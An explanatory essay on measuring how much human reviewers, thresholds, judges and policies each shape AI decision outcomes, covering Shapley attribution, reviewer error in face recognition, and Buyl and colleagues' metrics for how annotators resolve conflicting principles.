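Suppose a company wants to know who decides which of its chatbot's draft answers get withheld. A judge scores 1,000 drafts against a written policy. Drafts that score above 0.9 go to a reviewer, who withholds or releases them, and the chatbot sends the rest. At this threshold, 50 drafts reach the reviewer, who withholds 40. The company then tries a threshold of 0.7, another judge, a revised policy and a stricter reviewer. For simplicity, assume that nothing changes by chance.

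| Component changed | Outcomes changed with the threshold at 0.9 | Outcomes changed with the threshold at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold (moved to the other setting) | 100 | 100 |
| Judge | 30 | 40 |
| Policy text | 20 | 25 |
| Reviewer | 10 | 60 |

The reviewer appears to matter least at a setting of 0.9, but matters more than either the judge or the policy at 0.7. The same reviewers, with the same opinions, disagree about one draft in five at both settings. But they see 300 drafts at 0.7 instead of 50, so they disagree about 60 drafts instead of 10.

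The effects of the two changes are also not additive. Lowering the threshold alone withholds 100 more drafts and switching to the stricter reviewer alone withholds ten more, but making both changes withholds 160 more rather than 110. The other 50 drafts reach a reviewer only at the lower threshold, and only the stricter reviewer withholds them, so it would be wrong to credit them to just one of the changes.

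One way to divide the 160 changed outcomes between the two choices is to average each choice's effect over both possible orders. Lowering the threshold changes 100 outcomes if it happens first and 150 if it happens second, an average of 125. Changing the reviewer changes 10 if it happens first and 60 if it happens second, an average of 35. Game theorists call these averages Shapley values. They rank the two choices, but a manager still needs to know that 50 of the changes require both a lower threshold and a stricter reviewer.

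Face recognition provides a real example of this interaction. Edakoth and colleagues found that people accepted about 9% of the false matches that appear only at looser thresholds, but 21% of those that remain at a much stricter threshold, where the faces look more alike. If software compared ten million pairs of different people at a threshold that wrongly matches one pair in 1,000, reviewers would face 10,000 false matches and correct about 9,100. If the threshold wrongly matched only one pair in 100,000, they would face 100 and correct about 79.

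The stricter setting is still far safer, with about 21 uncorrected matches instead of 900. But the reviewers have much less influence, because they see fewer mistakes and miss a larger share of them. At the strictest setting, the share they missed also varied almost twofold between four software products of similar accuracy. The reviewers were untrained volunteers looking at especially difficult pairs, so professional staff might do better.

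The ranking also depends on which alternatives the tester tries. Moving a threshold from 0.9 to 0.89 might change almost nothing, while moving it to 0.5 might change hundreds of outcomes. The fairest comparison uses options that people seriously considered, which an auditor may find in meeting notes or change requests.

Reviewers are harder to swap than software because they may remember cases they have already seen. A company can assign cases to reviewers at random or have a second person review the same cases without seeing the first decision. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers write down their own judgment before they see the machine's. Comparing that judgment with the final decision shows how often the machine changed the reviewer's mind.

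### How annotators resolve conflicting principles

Buyl and colleagues measured in several ways how annotators pick the better of two responses, and found that annotators have too much latitude.

For each pair of responses, a principle such as "avoid harm" gets a value of 1 if it favours one response, −1 if it favours the other, and 0 if it favours neither. The annotator's choice, or lack of one, gets a value in the same way. There are then three possibilities:

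- **Consensus:** at least one principle has a preference, and no two principles disagree.
- **Conflict:** at least two principles favour different responses.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either response.

The principles settle the answer only when there is consensus. Buyl and colleagues call an annotator's choice arbitrary if it goes against a consensus, and measure how often this happens:

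arbitrariness = choices against the consensus ÷ all choices made when there was a consensus

The "supremacy" of principle *c* over principle *d* measures how often *c* wins when the two conflict:

supremacy of *c* over *d* = choices that agree with *c* ÷ all choices made when *c* and *d* conflict

Both formulas leave out pairs on which the annotator had no preference. If an annotator goes against the consensus on 30 of 200 pairs, the arbitrariness is 15%. If "avoid harm" and "be helpful" conflict on 50 pairs and the annotator sides with "avoid harm" on 35, the supremacy of "avoid harm" over "be helpful" is 0.7.

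Buyl and colleagues then give each principle a weight, much as chess ratings turn the results of many games into a score for each player. They choose the weights that best fit this formula across all the conflicts:

probability that *c* wins against *d* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(weight of *c* − weight of *d*))

A supremacy of 0.7 corresponds to a difference in weight of about 0.85. The weights put the principles in order of priority. Buyl and colleagues compare two annotators by the share of pairs of principles that the two rank in opposite orders. Their measure, the discretion discrepancy, is 0% for identical rankings, about 50% for unrelated ones, and 100% for reversed ones.

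The researchers applied these measures to two public datasets of human choices between pairs of responses, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF. They used 21 principles from an earlier project to write rules for AI with public input, and OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which response each principle favoured. Principles conflicted on only 15% to 20% of pairs.

| Who chose | Arbitrariness, Anthropic data | Arbitrariness, PKU data | Discrepancy from people, Anthropic data | Discrepancy from people, PKU data |
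|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Reward model based on Llama-3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama-3 8B before training on the preferences | 66.1% | 48.2% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama-3 8B after training on the preferences | 67.3% | 50.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

In Anthropic's data, which focus on avoiding harm, people gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, though no principle took priority in every conflict. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom.

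"Arbitrary" is a harsh word for the human choices, because the annotators were not working from these 21 principles. Someone who went against the consensus may have had a good reason that was not on the list. GPT-4o may also have misjudged what a principle favoured. The test mostly compared GPT-4o with itself, so its own score of less than 1% is not evidence of unusual consistency.

A reward model learns from human choices to score responses, and developers use its scores to train a language model. In the Llama-3 experiment, the reward model learned priorities quite close to people's, but training Llama-3 with it did not bring Llama-3's priorities any closer to people's. The annotators' way of resolving conflicts seems to have been lost in this last step. But the test measured only which of two responses Llama-3 preferred, so the training could still have changed the responses it writes.

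The measures also leave out the earlier human decisions to use these 21 principles and to have GPT-4o apply them. A tester could change either the principles or the model and count how many human choices move from "arbitrary" to justified.

### Responsibility and good judgment

A person can change many outcomes without being responsible for them. An employee may lower a threshold because a manager ordered it, or without being told what the setting controls. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two conditions for meaningful human control: "tracking", which means the system responds to the person's reasons, and "tracing", which means its behaviour can be traced to someone who understood it and could influence it. The uninformed employee does not meet the second condition, even if the new threshold changed many outcomes.

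People can also be responsible for an outcome even when replacing any one of them would not change it. Suppose either of two managers can waive a failed safety test, and both are willing to. Replacing one makes no difference because the other will still grant the waiver, so swapping them one at a time would give each an influence of zero. Yet replacing both with stricter people would stop the launch.

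Green warns that oversight policies move the blame for an algorithm's mistakes from the leaders who designed the process to front-line staff with little power. Measuring influence can help those staff by showing how few outcomes they could have changed. But a reviewer is still responsible for approving a mistake without looking if they had the time, information and authority to stop it.

Influence over an outcome does not show that a person's judgment was good. Lee and colleagues cite two studies in which people changed a machine's results in opposite ways. Call workers in Allegheny County reduced the gap between the shares of Black and white children's cases chosen for investigation from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. In Kentucky, judges overrode a recommended default to set harsher bail conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

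A seeded test can measure good judgment when there is a right answer, as with a command that would plainly destroy someone's data. University admissions have no right answer, because staff must weigh academic results against a student's circumstances and the university's other aims. Lee and colleagues could still measure whether a different score changed the decision without having to judge who deserved a place.
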